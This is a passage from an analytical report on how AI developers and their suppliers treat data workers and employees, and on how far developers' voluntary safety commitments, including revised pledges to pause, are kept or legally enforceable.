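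Insightful puts Mercor's savings at up to $9 million a week. That is $300 a week for each of 30,000 contractors, which would mean either that there was a great deal of fraud or that the estimate is too high. Activity data can also mislead. A chemist who spends 25 minutes working through a reaction on paper produces no keystrokes, and may appear on the dashboard to be not working. A reviewer could check by asking the chemist or reading the answer that followed, which an automatic rule would not do.

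Removal from a project is the least documented stage. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers in general by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. A platform can stop offering someone tasks without formally dismissing them. Insightful's case study does not specify whether a person at Mercor must approve such a decision or whether the contractor can appeal it.

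Contractors have challenged these practices in court. By late April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven lawsuits, The Jerusalem Post reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Several followed a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that the plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used candidates' interviews to train AI models. According to Law in Action, contractor David Bevvino-Berv says in a class action filed on 21 April that Insightful captured his use of his bank account and health-insurance portals. Mercor says it complies with the law and "strongly" disputes "the speculative claims".

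No court has yet tested these allegations, but Insightful's own marketing supports part of one. The company advertises that its software gives Mercor "and its AI lab clients visibility into what workers are doing", down to the individual. This does not establish that any client looked at a screenshot or saw anyone's bank balance, but a developer that buys from Mercor would find it harder to claim it did not know about the monitoring.

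Another plaintiff alleges that reviewers encouraged contractors to submit real material from their employers, lightly disguised, and marked down work that protected confidential information. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work*, OpenAI and the supplier Handshake AI have also asked contractors for files from past jobs, though the companies told contractors to remove private data and provided a tool to help. If a contractor misses a client's name in a spreadsheet, the developer still receives the file, and the contractor may have broken a confidentiality agreement with a former employer.

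Platforms can operate with less monitoring. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, gave Appen 4 out of 10, but after Fairwork's review Appen improved its appeals process and stopped at least some of its screen monitoring. Employees can be monitored too. xAI told tutors on its own staff to install Hubstaff, a program that monitors workers' computer activity.

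### Google's contracted raters

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employed between 1,400 and 1,800 people in early 2025 to rate and improve the output of Google's AI products. Some were "super raters", who needed a master's degree or a doctorate. Ricardo Levario, who led tasks for one such team, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic then banned discussion of these topics on its internal social channels, and in February 2025 it fired him for breaking the ban.

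The Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a recording in which a manager urged staff to "share memes" and treated pay as a matter for private conversations. American law protects employees who discuss their pay with each other, so the recording could count against GlobalLogic. The company did not immediately comment.

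Google replied that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. It added that it chooses suppliers carefully and audits them against its code of conduct. The code requires suppliers to let workers organise, subject to local law, and to accept grievances without retaliation. If the union's account is right, GlobalLogic broke Google's code as well as the law. Google has not said publicly whether it investigated.

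More than 200 raters lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which cites a WIRED report. They were told that the project was ramping down. *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that many believed GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay, and that some feared they were "being set up to replace themselves". Google again referred questions about the raters' employment to GlobalLogic.

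Raters' fear of being replaced is reasonable on technical grounds. A company with 100,000 human-scored answers can train a second model to predict the scores, then compare its predictions with human scores on answers left out of the training. Once the predictions match human scores about as often as raters match each other, the company needs raters only for unusual cases and spot checks.

Google was reportedly developing a model to rate answers, though Tom's Hardware could not tell whether it was ready to take over the work. Google had earlier told The Guardian, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That may be true of the chatbot even if the ratings were used to train a separate model to imitate the raters. The reports make such training plausible, but they do not show that it caused the layoffs. Either a labour dispute or a shrinking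 project would be enough to explain them, and all three explanations could be true at once.

No developer's usage policy forbids a company from using data from workers to automate their jobs. The raters' strongest complaint under Google's published rules is therefore about retaliation.

### Does paying a supplier transfer responsibility?

Google's *Our approach to working with suppliers and staffing partners around the world* states that contractors "are not, and have never been, Google employees" and that the suppliers set all working conditions, including wages. This is partly a legal position, but in April 2026 the US labour board ruled that Google was a joint employer of writers and analysts supplied by Accenture and had to bargain with their union, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will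 Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling* that Google maintained it "is not their employer", and both sides took the case to appeals courts. The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters.

Whoever legally employs the workers, the developers do not accept outsourcing as an excuse from their suppliers. OpenAI's code forbids suppliers to "use third parties to directly or indirectly avoid legal or Code obligations", and Google holds suppliers responsible for imposing its code on their subcontractors. By the same reasoning, a developer that buys data work has to impose suitable rules and check that suppliers follow them. Google does some of this through its code and audits, so it does not disclaim all responsibility.

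The rules for suppliers are weaker, however, than what the developers ask of customers who build on their models.

| Developer | Asked of customers | Asked of firms that supply data workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Human review of high-stakes actions in employment; no monitoring of private information without authorisation | Monitoring and algorithmic management that are lawful, disclosed and proportionate; no stated requirement of human review |
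| Google | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions; no tracking without consent | No arbitrary interference with privacy; nothing on automated decisions |
| Anthropic | Qualified human review, disclosure to the worker, and consent to tracking | Unpublished |

Suppose a staffing firm uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that removes contractors from projects without human review. OpenAI could suspend the firm's account. If the same firm supplied data workers to OpenAI and removed them with another company's software, it could probably comply with the supplier code by telling the workers about the software and arguing that the system was proportionate, even though they would lose the same income as in the first case.

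The gap might be justified because a customer uses OpenAI's technology to make the decision, and OpenAI has a particular duty to prevent misuse of its own product. But OpenAI also has a particular connection with the data workers, because they work for its benefit and it pays for their work. It can probably find out more about them as well. Its code requires suppliers to get approval for AI tools that access OpenAI's data, which arguably include an AI monitoring program that takes screenshots of OpenAI's tasks.

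OpenAI's public position partly meets this test. Its code includes the disclosure that Anthropic asks of customers, though OpenAI does not ask this of its own customers. The code lacks the human review that OpenAI does ask of them. It is also too recent to apply to the conduct alleged in the April lawsuits, and its effect depends on audits whose results OpenAI has not published. Google's code falls further short of its rules for customers. Anthropic's result is unknown, but the company could change that by publishing the wellness standards in its contracts without the prices.

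Developers have a reason under American labour law not to close the gap. The more closely a company controls how a supplier treats its workers, the easier it is for a union to argue that the company is their joint employer. A developer whose own staff approved every removal at Mercor would invite that argument. Requiring someone at Mercor to review each removal would be a much smaller step, comparable to the 60-hour limit on the working week that OpenAI and Google already impose on suppliers.

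## What a company's conduct at work shows about its promises

Outsiders rarely see how an AI developer decides whether a dangerous model is safe to release, but they can sometimes see how it treats its applicants, employees and contractors. Critics often use that conduct to judge how much to trust what the company says about other matters.

1. A company controls its own workplace.
2. It is therefore able to follow there the rules it recommends to others.
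3. If it does not follow a rule, it values that rule less than it claims to.
4. Its other promises therefore deserve less trust.

### Testing the argument

Large companies have less control over their workplaces than the argument assumes. Amazon says it does not tell managers to consider AI use in evaluations, yet employees describe managers who set targets for it. Meta's chief technology officer says one researcher put employees' data where it should not have gone. But developers do not excuse their customers on these grounds. A bank that used Claude to dismiss staff without review could not excuse itself by blaming a branch manager. Executives also plainly made some of the decisions themselves, such as Meta's initial refusal to let employees opt out of its tracking programme. A programme that executives approve and defend is much stronger evidence about a company than one person's lapse.

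A company can control its workplace and still find a rule too expensive to follow. If Larkfield, the invented developer, gave its engineers an hour to review each code change while rivals gave theirs five minutes, it might lose customers. This excuse works only for rules that give rivals an advantage when Larkfield follows them, which telling applicants that a model ranked them does not. The customers who have to follow Larkfield's rules also have competitors, so if Larkfield finds a rule too expensive, it should at least warn them.

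A company's values are much harder to infer from its conduct. A doctor who smokes may sincerely believe that smoking kills. A company may break its own rule through haste or ignorance, or because it thinks the rule is for people with less expertise. It may also have written the rule to limit its legal liability, without claiming to care much about the rule itself.

A company's response when someone points out the mismatch helps to separate these explanations. Once a reporter has asked about it, the leadership can no longer claim ignorance, and if they leave it in place for a year, the company probably does not value the rule much. A quick correction is a better sign, but it may only show that the company dislikes bad publicity. For example, xAI let some tutors wait for a company laptop only after Business Insider asked about the monitoring software on the tutors' own computers.

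The last step in the argument, from one broken rule to doubt about all the company's other promises, depends on whether conduct in one area predicts conduct in another. There is less evidence that it does than critics tend to assume.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true, and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can still be useful. Two friends who want to meet can name a café and believe each other, because neither gains by lying. It is less useful when the speaker wants the listener to believe the statement whether or not it is true, and every AI developer wants customers and regulators to think it is responsible.

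A costly signal is conduct that is harder or more expensive for an insincere party than for a sincere one. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which showed that employers could learn something about a worker's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing, as long as able people found it easier to complete. An ethics institute, however expensive, is not a costly signal in this sense, because it costs an insincere company as much as a sincere one. Letting former employees criticise the company freely is one, because it does the company little harm if they have nothing damaging to say and a lot if they do.

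Suppose Larkfield tells customers that workers must be free to refuse to have their screens recorded for AI training. An outsider who knows nothing else about Larkfield puts the chance that it is sincere at 50%. A company that follows this rule loses valuable recordings when workers refuse. Suppose sincere firms follow it 80% of the time and insincere firms 30%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms like Larkfield, half are sincere. Forty of the sincere firms and 15 of the insincere ones follow the rule, so if Larkfield follows it, the chance that it is sincere is 40 out of 55, or about 73%. The other 10 sincere firms and 35 insincere ones break the rule, so if Larkfield breaks it, the chance is 10 out of 45, or about 22%.

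Following a rule is weaker evidence of sincerity when the rule is easy to follow. Adding a sentence about AI to an email to applicants takes almost no effort, so perhaps 90% of sincere firms and 80% of insincere firms would do it.

| Rule | Sincere firms that follow it | Insincere firms that follow it | Chance of sincerity if Larkfield follows it | Chance if Larkfield breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
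| Costly | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Cheap | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Cheap and hard to break by accident | 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |

A company therefore earns very little credit for following a rule that is easy to follow, but breaking one can be strong evidence that it is insincere if a sincere company would hardly ever do so.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. After Larkfield broke the costly rule, someone who had been 80% sure of its sincerity would still be 53% sure, while someone who had been 20% sure would drop to 7%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same event, yet they would disagree about whether to trust the company.

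These figures also assume that the outsider knows what Larkfield did. Suppose the outsider relies on the press, which reports 70% of breaches of the costly rule and wrongly accuses 20% of the firms that follow it. A report that Larkfield broke the rule would then lower the estimate only to about 35%. The account of OpenAI using ChatGPT to search for leakers comes from a single anonymous source, so it is likewise weaker evidence than a confirmed breach would be.

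### Which workplace rules are informative

A rule is most informative when sincere and insincere companies would behave differently under it. Most legal requirements don't meet this condition. Meta kept its tracking software off its European employees' computers because EU law does not allow such monitoring, so that decision is weak evidence that it respects privacy. A rule that the company never recommended to others, such as Anthropic's early ban on AI in job applications, can't be used to test its consistency.

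Letting employees refuse to supply training data is a better test, because the company gives up something it wants. Giving human reviewers enough time to disagree with a model is also a better test, though outsiders can seldom see how long a review takes. Publishing figures on how whistleblowers fared would also be informative, because they would embarrass a company that punishes whistleblowers. None of the developers that the Future of Life Institute scored on whistleblowing publishes such figures, so the first to do so would stand out.

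The timing of a change affects how strongly it suggests that a company is sincere. OpenAI stopped making employees' equity depend on their silence after press coverage had made the practice very damaging to keep, and an insincere company would probably have done the same. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses two months after that story broke, when doing so was likely to earn more praise than usual. Both changes helped employees, but each would have been stronger evidence of sincerity a year earlier.

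Following a rule that is hard to follow can also become weaker evidence of sincerity. If critics start to judge every developer by whether staff can refuse recording, insincere companies have more reason to let them refuse. Once 70% of insincere companies follow the rule instead of 30%, following it raises the estimate of a company's sincerity only to 53%, the same as for the easy rule.

### Policies that exist for show

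The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal policies because regulators, investors and the public expect them, whether or not the policies help with the work. When a policy gets in the way, managers keep it on paper and let the work go on as before. They also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between policy and practice.

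A company's policy can mislead outsiders even if nobody intended to deceive them. Larkfield's legal department might write a policy on human review in good faith, while its personnel department, which has 600 support staff to assess by Friday, signs whatever assessments the model produces.

In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that some large American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares but did not carry them out. Companies were more likely to do this when their executives had more power over the board, and when those executives knew from experience that a company could get away with it. This is a reason to worry about AI developers whose executives can overrule their safety staff.

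Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that as outside monitoring grows, organisations increasingly carry out their policies, but the policies may have little connection with their stated purpose. A company where a senior engineer approves every AI-written change in three minutes has this problem, even though it would pass an audit that counted approvals.

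In *Behavioral Integrity* (2002), Tony Simons proposed studying how closely employees think a manager's words match the manager's deeds. In 2015, he and three colleagues combined the results of later studies and found that employees who see a close match tend to trust their managers more and perform better. Most of this research relies on surveys, so people who already like their manager may give better answers to every question. The research supports the claim that broken promises at work damage employees' trust, but it does not test whether outsiders can use those broken promises to predict what a company will do with a dangerous model.

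### Does conduct in one area predict another?

Studies of individuals give mixed evidence on whether people behave consistently across settings. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that dishonesty in one situation was a poor guide to dishonesty in another. But John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana found in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019) that companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had used a website for extramarital affairs were more than twice as likely to have engaged in corporate misconduct. No comparable study of AI developers exists, and there are too few such companies for a good one.

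The Future of Life Institute's index gives only limited support to the idea that good conduct is a general trait of a company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains, from risk assessment to governance. But the institute compared companies largely on what they publish, and a company with a big policy staff can publish a lot on every subject. Meta's rank also varies by domain. It comes fourth in five of them but falls behind two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, on current harms.

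Even if conduct in different areas is related, conduct in one area is much weaker evidence about another. Suppose 60% of firms that are sincere about staff privacy are also sincere about model safety, compared with 40% of other firms. When Larkfield breaks its costly privacy rule, the chance that it is sincere about privacy falls from 50% to 22%, but the chance that it is sincere about safety falls only from 50% to about 44%.

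Poor treatment of staff privacy can still be more direct evidence about model safety, because privacy and safety depend partly on the same skills. When Meta left employees' private conversations open to anyone inside the company, it failed to control who could read sensitive files. A developer needs the same kind of control to stop an insider from copying a model's weights. Meta may guard its weights with separate systems and better staff, so the failure does not prove that the weights are at risk, but it is a good reason to ask whether they are. This argument is about competence, so it would hold even if everyone at Meta cared deeply about privacy.

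Some safety measures require more monitoring of staff. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work once its models can greatly speed up research, and to have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and artificial. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their White House commitments, gave credit for programmes to detect insider threats. A developer that did not monitor how its staff used model weights would respect their privacy but score worse on security.

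Covert or compulsory recording is a bad sign about how a company treats people it has power over if volunteers could serve the same purpose. Disclosed logging of who opens a model's weights is closer to a sign that the company takes theft seriously, so not all monitoring should be treated as a warning sign.

### How well companies kept their White House commitments

Researchers can also assess promises directly by scoring companies' compliance, without studying their workplaces. In the best example, Wang and colleagues scored companies using what the companies had published about themselves. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams.

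Behind OpenAI, which came first, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. (xAI had not signed.)

The scores on the individual indicators fit the idea of costly signals quite well. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection got the one for empowering their trust and safety teams. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which is harder to explain by cost, since a large company could easily afford it.

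High scores can also overstate what a company has done. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got it automatically because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

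The study cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Those six might have behaved the same way without any commitments, because they had the largest safety teams and the most public attention. Finding out would require comparing each company's practices before and after it signed.

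No one appears to have repeated the scoring with 2026 evidence. The closest thing is the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers much more than the White House commitments. Its summary calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing differences between what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say and how their companies behave in business and politics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Mistral, which came last, objecting that the approach penalises developers who release their models openly.

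### Weakened promises to pause

The index's most serious finding about promises is that four developers have weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, though the changes differ more than that summary suggests.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | Recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry; promises more modest ones regardless of rivals |
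| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk stayed critical despite safeguards | Still requires safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols | Response plans centre on safeguards, with no mention of a hold |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk | "Develop with Mitigations", and continue only if risks are acceptable |

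Anthropic made the most discussed change in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. It described the problem as one of collective action, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

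The old promise was less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, but from the second version it allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. A second reason they report for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

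In exchange, Anthropic promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. It kept its existing protections, but it now only recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

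The collective-action argument is persuasive against a long pause, which could let a less careful company take the lead, but it cannot justify leaving out measures that would put a company at little disadvantage. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before deploying its most capable models. They add that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should press for regulation harder than Anthropic has.

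*Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on OpenAI's exception. The company says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met these conditions, but outsiders could at least check whether it had announced the adjustment. The *Preparedness Framework* still rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks.

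Google DeepMind softened its language in stages. In May 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. In the second version, a response plan "may involve" a hold. The passage on response plans in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not mention one. Safeguards against misuse are now a condition only for outside release, not for internal use or further development. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives. The April 2026 update also added a lower set of capability levels meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

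The heading "Develop with Mitigations" in Meta's new framework makes the case against the company look stronger than it is. The earlier framework (Meta, 2025) said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says Meta will continue developing such a model only once validated safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower. If no safeguard could do that, Meta would still have to stop. The update also covers the danger of losing control of an AI system, and a model can now reach the high threshold by contributing "substantially" to a catastrophe. Meta calls the new version more rigorous, which is at least partly true, though it is harder to hold the company to stopping now that it has dropped its plain promise to do so.

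### Breaking a promise and revising it

A company breaks a promise when it acts against one that is still in force, and revises a promise when it announces the change before acting on it. Suppose Larkfield promises on 1 March never to record employees' screens without their consent. If it starts recording everyone on 1 June without notice, it has broken the promise. If it announces on 1 May that the promise will end in a month, it has revised the promise, and employees have time to object, move their personal files or look for another job. If it starts recording on 1 June and quietly edits the promise on its website the next day, it has broken the promise and tried to hide it.

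By this standard Anthropic revised its promise to pause. It published the new terms and its reasons, and said that the situation it feared, in which rivals race ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". There is no public evidence that Anthropic had passed a point at which the old policy required a pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

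The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. They have a reasonable point about promises to pause. Such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws it as that time approaches removes most of its value, even if it does so openly. According to Semafor, one board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not change his mind when he heard the Sirens.

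Williams and Freund write that Anthropic also gave the impression that its pledge was binding and did not correct it. Employees may have joined, and officials may have held back from regulating, partly because of that impression. Openly revising the pledge does not repair this, because those people made their decisions under the old terms.

A secret breach is therefore evidence that a company will deceive people, while an open revision is evidence that it will keep its promises only until they become too burdensome. After an open revision, outsiders should read the company's next promise as a description of its current plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went through four more versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but anyone relying on the policy has to keep checking which version is in force.

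The reasons for these revisions also limit what workplace conduct can predict. Larkfield can have a person review every dismissal whatever its rivals do, so its handling of dismissals is a fair test of whether it will accept a modest burden for something it says it values. But keeping a promise to pause could make the company lose its place in the industry, a risk that personnel decisions don't carry. A developer could treat its staff impeccably and still abandon a pause when a competitor was about to overtake it.

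A company can also slow down after dropping a pledge. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. Anthropic lost time against its competitors, so the delay is better evidence than the old pledge that the company will sometimes slow down, though a short delay is little guide to whether it would accept a long one.

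## What makes a voluntary commitment enforceable

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Newer promises have the same weakness. In autumn 2026, AI executives visiting the White House made a safety agreement that Donald Trump called "morally binding". Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, contrasted this agreement with a set of AI laws that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a day later, which included a ban on firing people by AI alone.

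A promise is enforceable if someone has the right to act on it, can prove that the company broke it, and can get a remedy the company would rather avoid. American law offers a few ways to enforce a company's own statements. Other laws set minimum standards for employers, whatever they have promised.

### False statements to the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. To win a case, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove intent. Only the FTC can sue under this part of the act, though states have similar laws.

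Suppose Larkfield's website states that a person reviews every dismissal at the company, while its software sends the notices automatically. The statement is false, but to call it deceptive, the FTC would have to argue that consumers choose a chatbot partly by how its maker treats staff. The FTC would have an even weaker case based on Larkfield's usage policy, because a rule telling customers to review dismissals makes no claim about Larkfield's own, so Larkfield deceives nobody by ignoring it internally. A developer can therefore fail the consistency test without breaking the law on deception, unless it has also claimed to follow the rule itself.

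A company's public statements about working conditions can lead to lawsuits. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike under state law over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such a defence could count as commercial speech, which gets less protection if it is false. Nike settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were true. Californian voters have since made such suits harder by requiring plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

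The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and it can then seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order on users' privacy. The FTC has sometimes acted for employees too. In 2009 it accused the pharmacy chain CVS of failing to secure its employees' and customers' personal information. Meta's failure to keep employees' recordings "tightly controlled", as it had said it would, might support a similar case, but the FTC is not known to have opened one.

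### Safety frameworks with legal force

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to making a developer's own promises binding. It requires a developer to write a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can take the developer to court for breaking it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists failure to comply with the framework among the grounds for a penalty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how the company follows its framework.

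Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A public finding that a developer broke its safety framework would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

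A company can also change its framework. If Larkfield's framework requires outside tests before staff use a new model, Larkfield breaks the law by skipping them in March, unless it deleted the requirement in February and published its reasons. SB 53 therefore penalises companies that break their promises but does little about those that revise them, and developers mostly revised their promises to pause. Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy, although a false statement about catastrophic risk there could still be illegal.

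Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law, after California's and New York's, and the first to require annual independent audits. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) sets out the terms. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must list every material deviation with the developer's explanation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

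Illinois's requirement that developers hire an auditor would answer the complaint that they assess their own work, but it does not begin until January 2028. The duty to publish a framework starts at the same time, and developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

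Neither law does much for ordinary employees. Both focus on catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Meta's exposure of its employees' private conversations fell far below that threshold. The laws do cover internal use of models, through the regular risk summaries that developers send the state.

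The whistleblower protections are also narrow. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of specified safety incidents. SB 53 does not cover a recruiter who finds that nobody reads the applications a model rejects. That recruiter would need a general law, such as the section of California's Labor Code that protects people who report suspected illegality, and that law might not help if the company had broken only its own policy.

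### What investors can enforce

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which gives more people a reason to check what it says. If the document that registers shares for sale contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. To sue over a statement made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, investors must show that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also bring cases.

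Investors can sue over a false claim only if it matters to an investment. A false claim that Anthropic had tested a model for dangerous abilities might matter, since a disaster could ruin the company. A false claim that recruiters read every application probably would not, unless it concealed a large legal liability.

Courts also give companies wide latitude in describing their values. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the company's published ethics code, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code was aspirational and did not promise that everyone would follow it. This gives company lawyers a reason to replace "we do" with "we aim to". Going public could therefore make Anthropic's promises more reliable but also vaguer.

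Employees can also help enforce a commitment. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that an SEC rule bars anyone from impeding the reporting of a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An engineer who knows that a safety claim to investors is false could take the evidence to the SEC and might receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a large case. But the SEC has lately used the rule less, and as of March its current leadership had brought only one AI-related fraud case. Debevoise warns companies that the time limit for bringing fraud claims extends beyond this administration.

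### Employment contracts and unions

Employees can sue over a broken promise if it was part of their contract. In 1985, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a staff manual's promise to dismiss people only for good cause could bind the employer, unless the manual included a clear and prominent disclaimer. American staff manuals now commonly include one. A message from an executive is even harder to enforce, because it is seldom part of a bargain and because an employer that can dismiss people at will can usually change their future terms of employment.

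Data workers employed by a supplier face a further obstacle because they are not parties to the developer's contract with that supplier. Workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers sued in the American courts to enforce the company's code of conduct, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2009. It found that the code gave Walmart a right to inspect the factories but no duty to the workers in them. Workers at OpenAI's suppliers could face the same problem if they tried to enforce its supplier code.

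A voluntary commitment is much easier to enforce when it is part of a union contract. In December 2023, Microsoft and the union at ZeniMax, a video-game company it owns, agreed to put Microsoft's published AI principles into their collective agreement. Microsoft also agreed to notify the union when AI might affect its members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked. If Microsoft doesn't, the union can file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator. An arbitrator might struggle to apply a principle such as treating people fairly, but can easily establish whether the union received a notice.

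The agreement covered a few hundred game testers. Most office staff at the AI developers have no union contract, so few of them could use this method. However, any developer could do something similar by writing a rule on human review into its employment contracts.

### European rules on AI at work

European employers must follow some AI rules whether or not they have promised to. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

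The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks according to behaviour, or monitor performance. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system, and must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the ban on emotion recognition is the main part of the act that protects employees directly.

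European data protection law already provides much of the enforceable protection that voluntary commitments lack. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting personal data and may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Regulators seldom accept employees' consent as a basis, because people who depend on a salary can't easily refuse. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect employees. Employees can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

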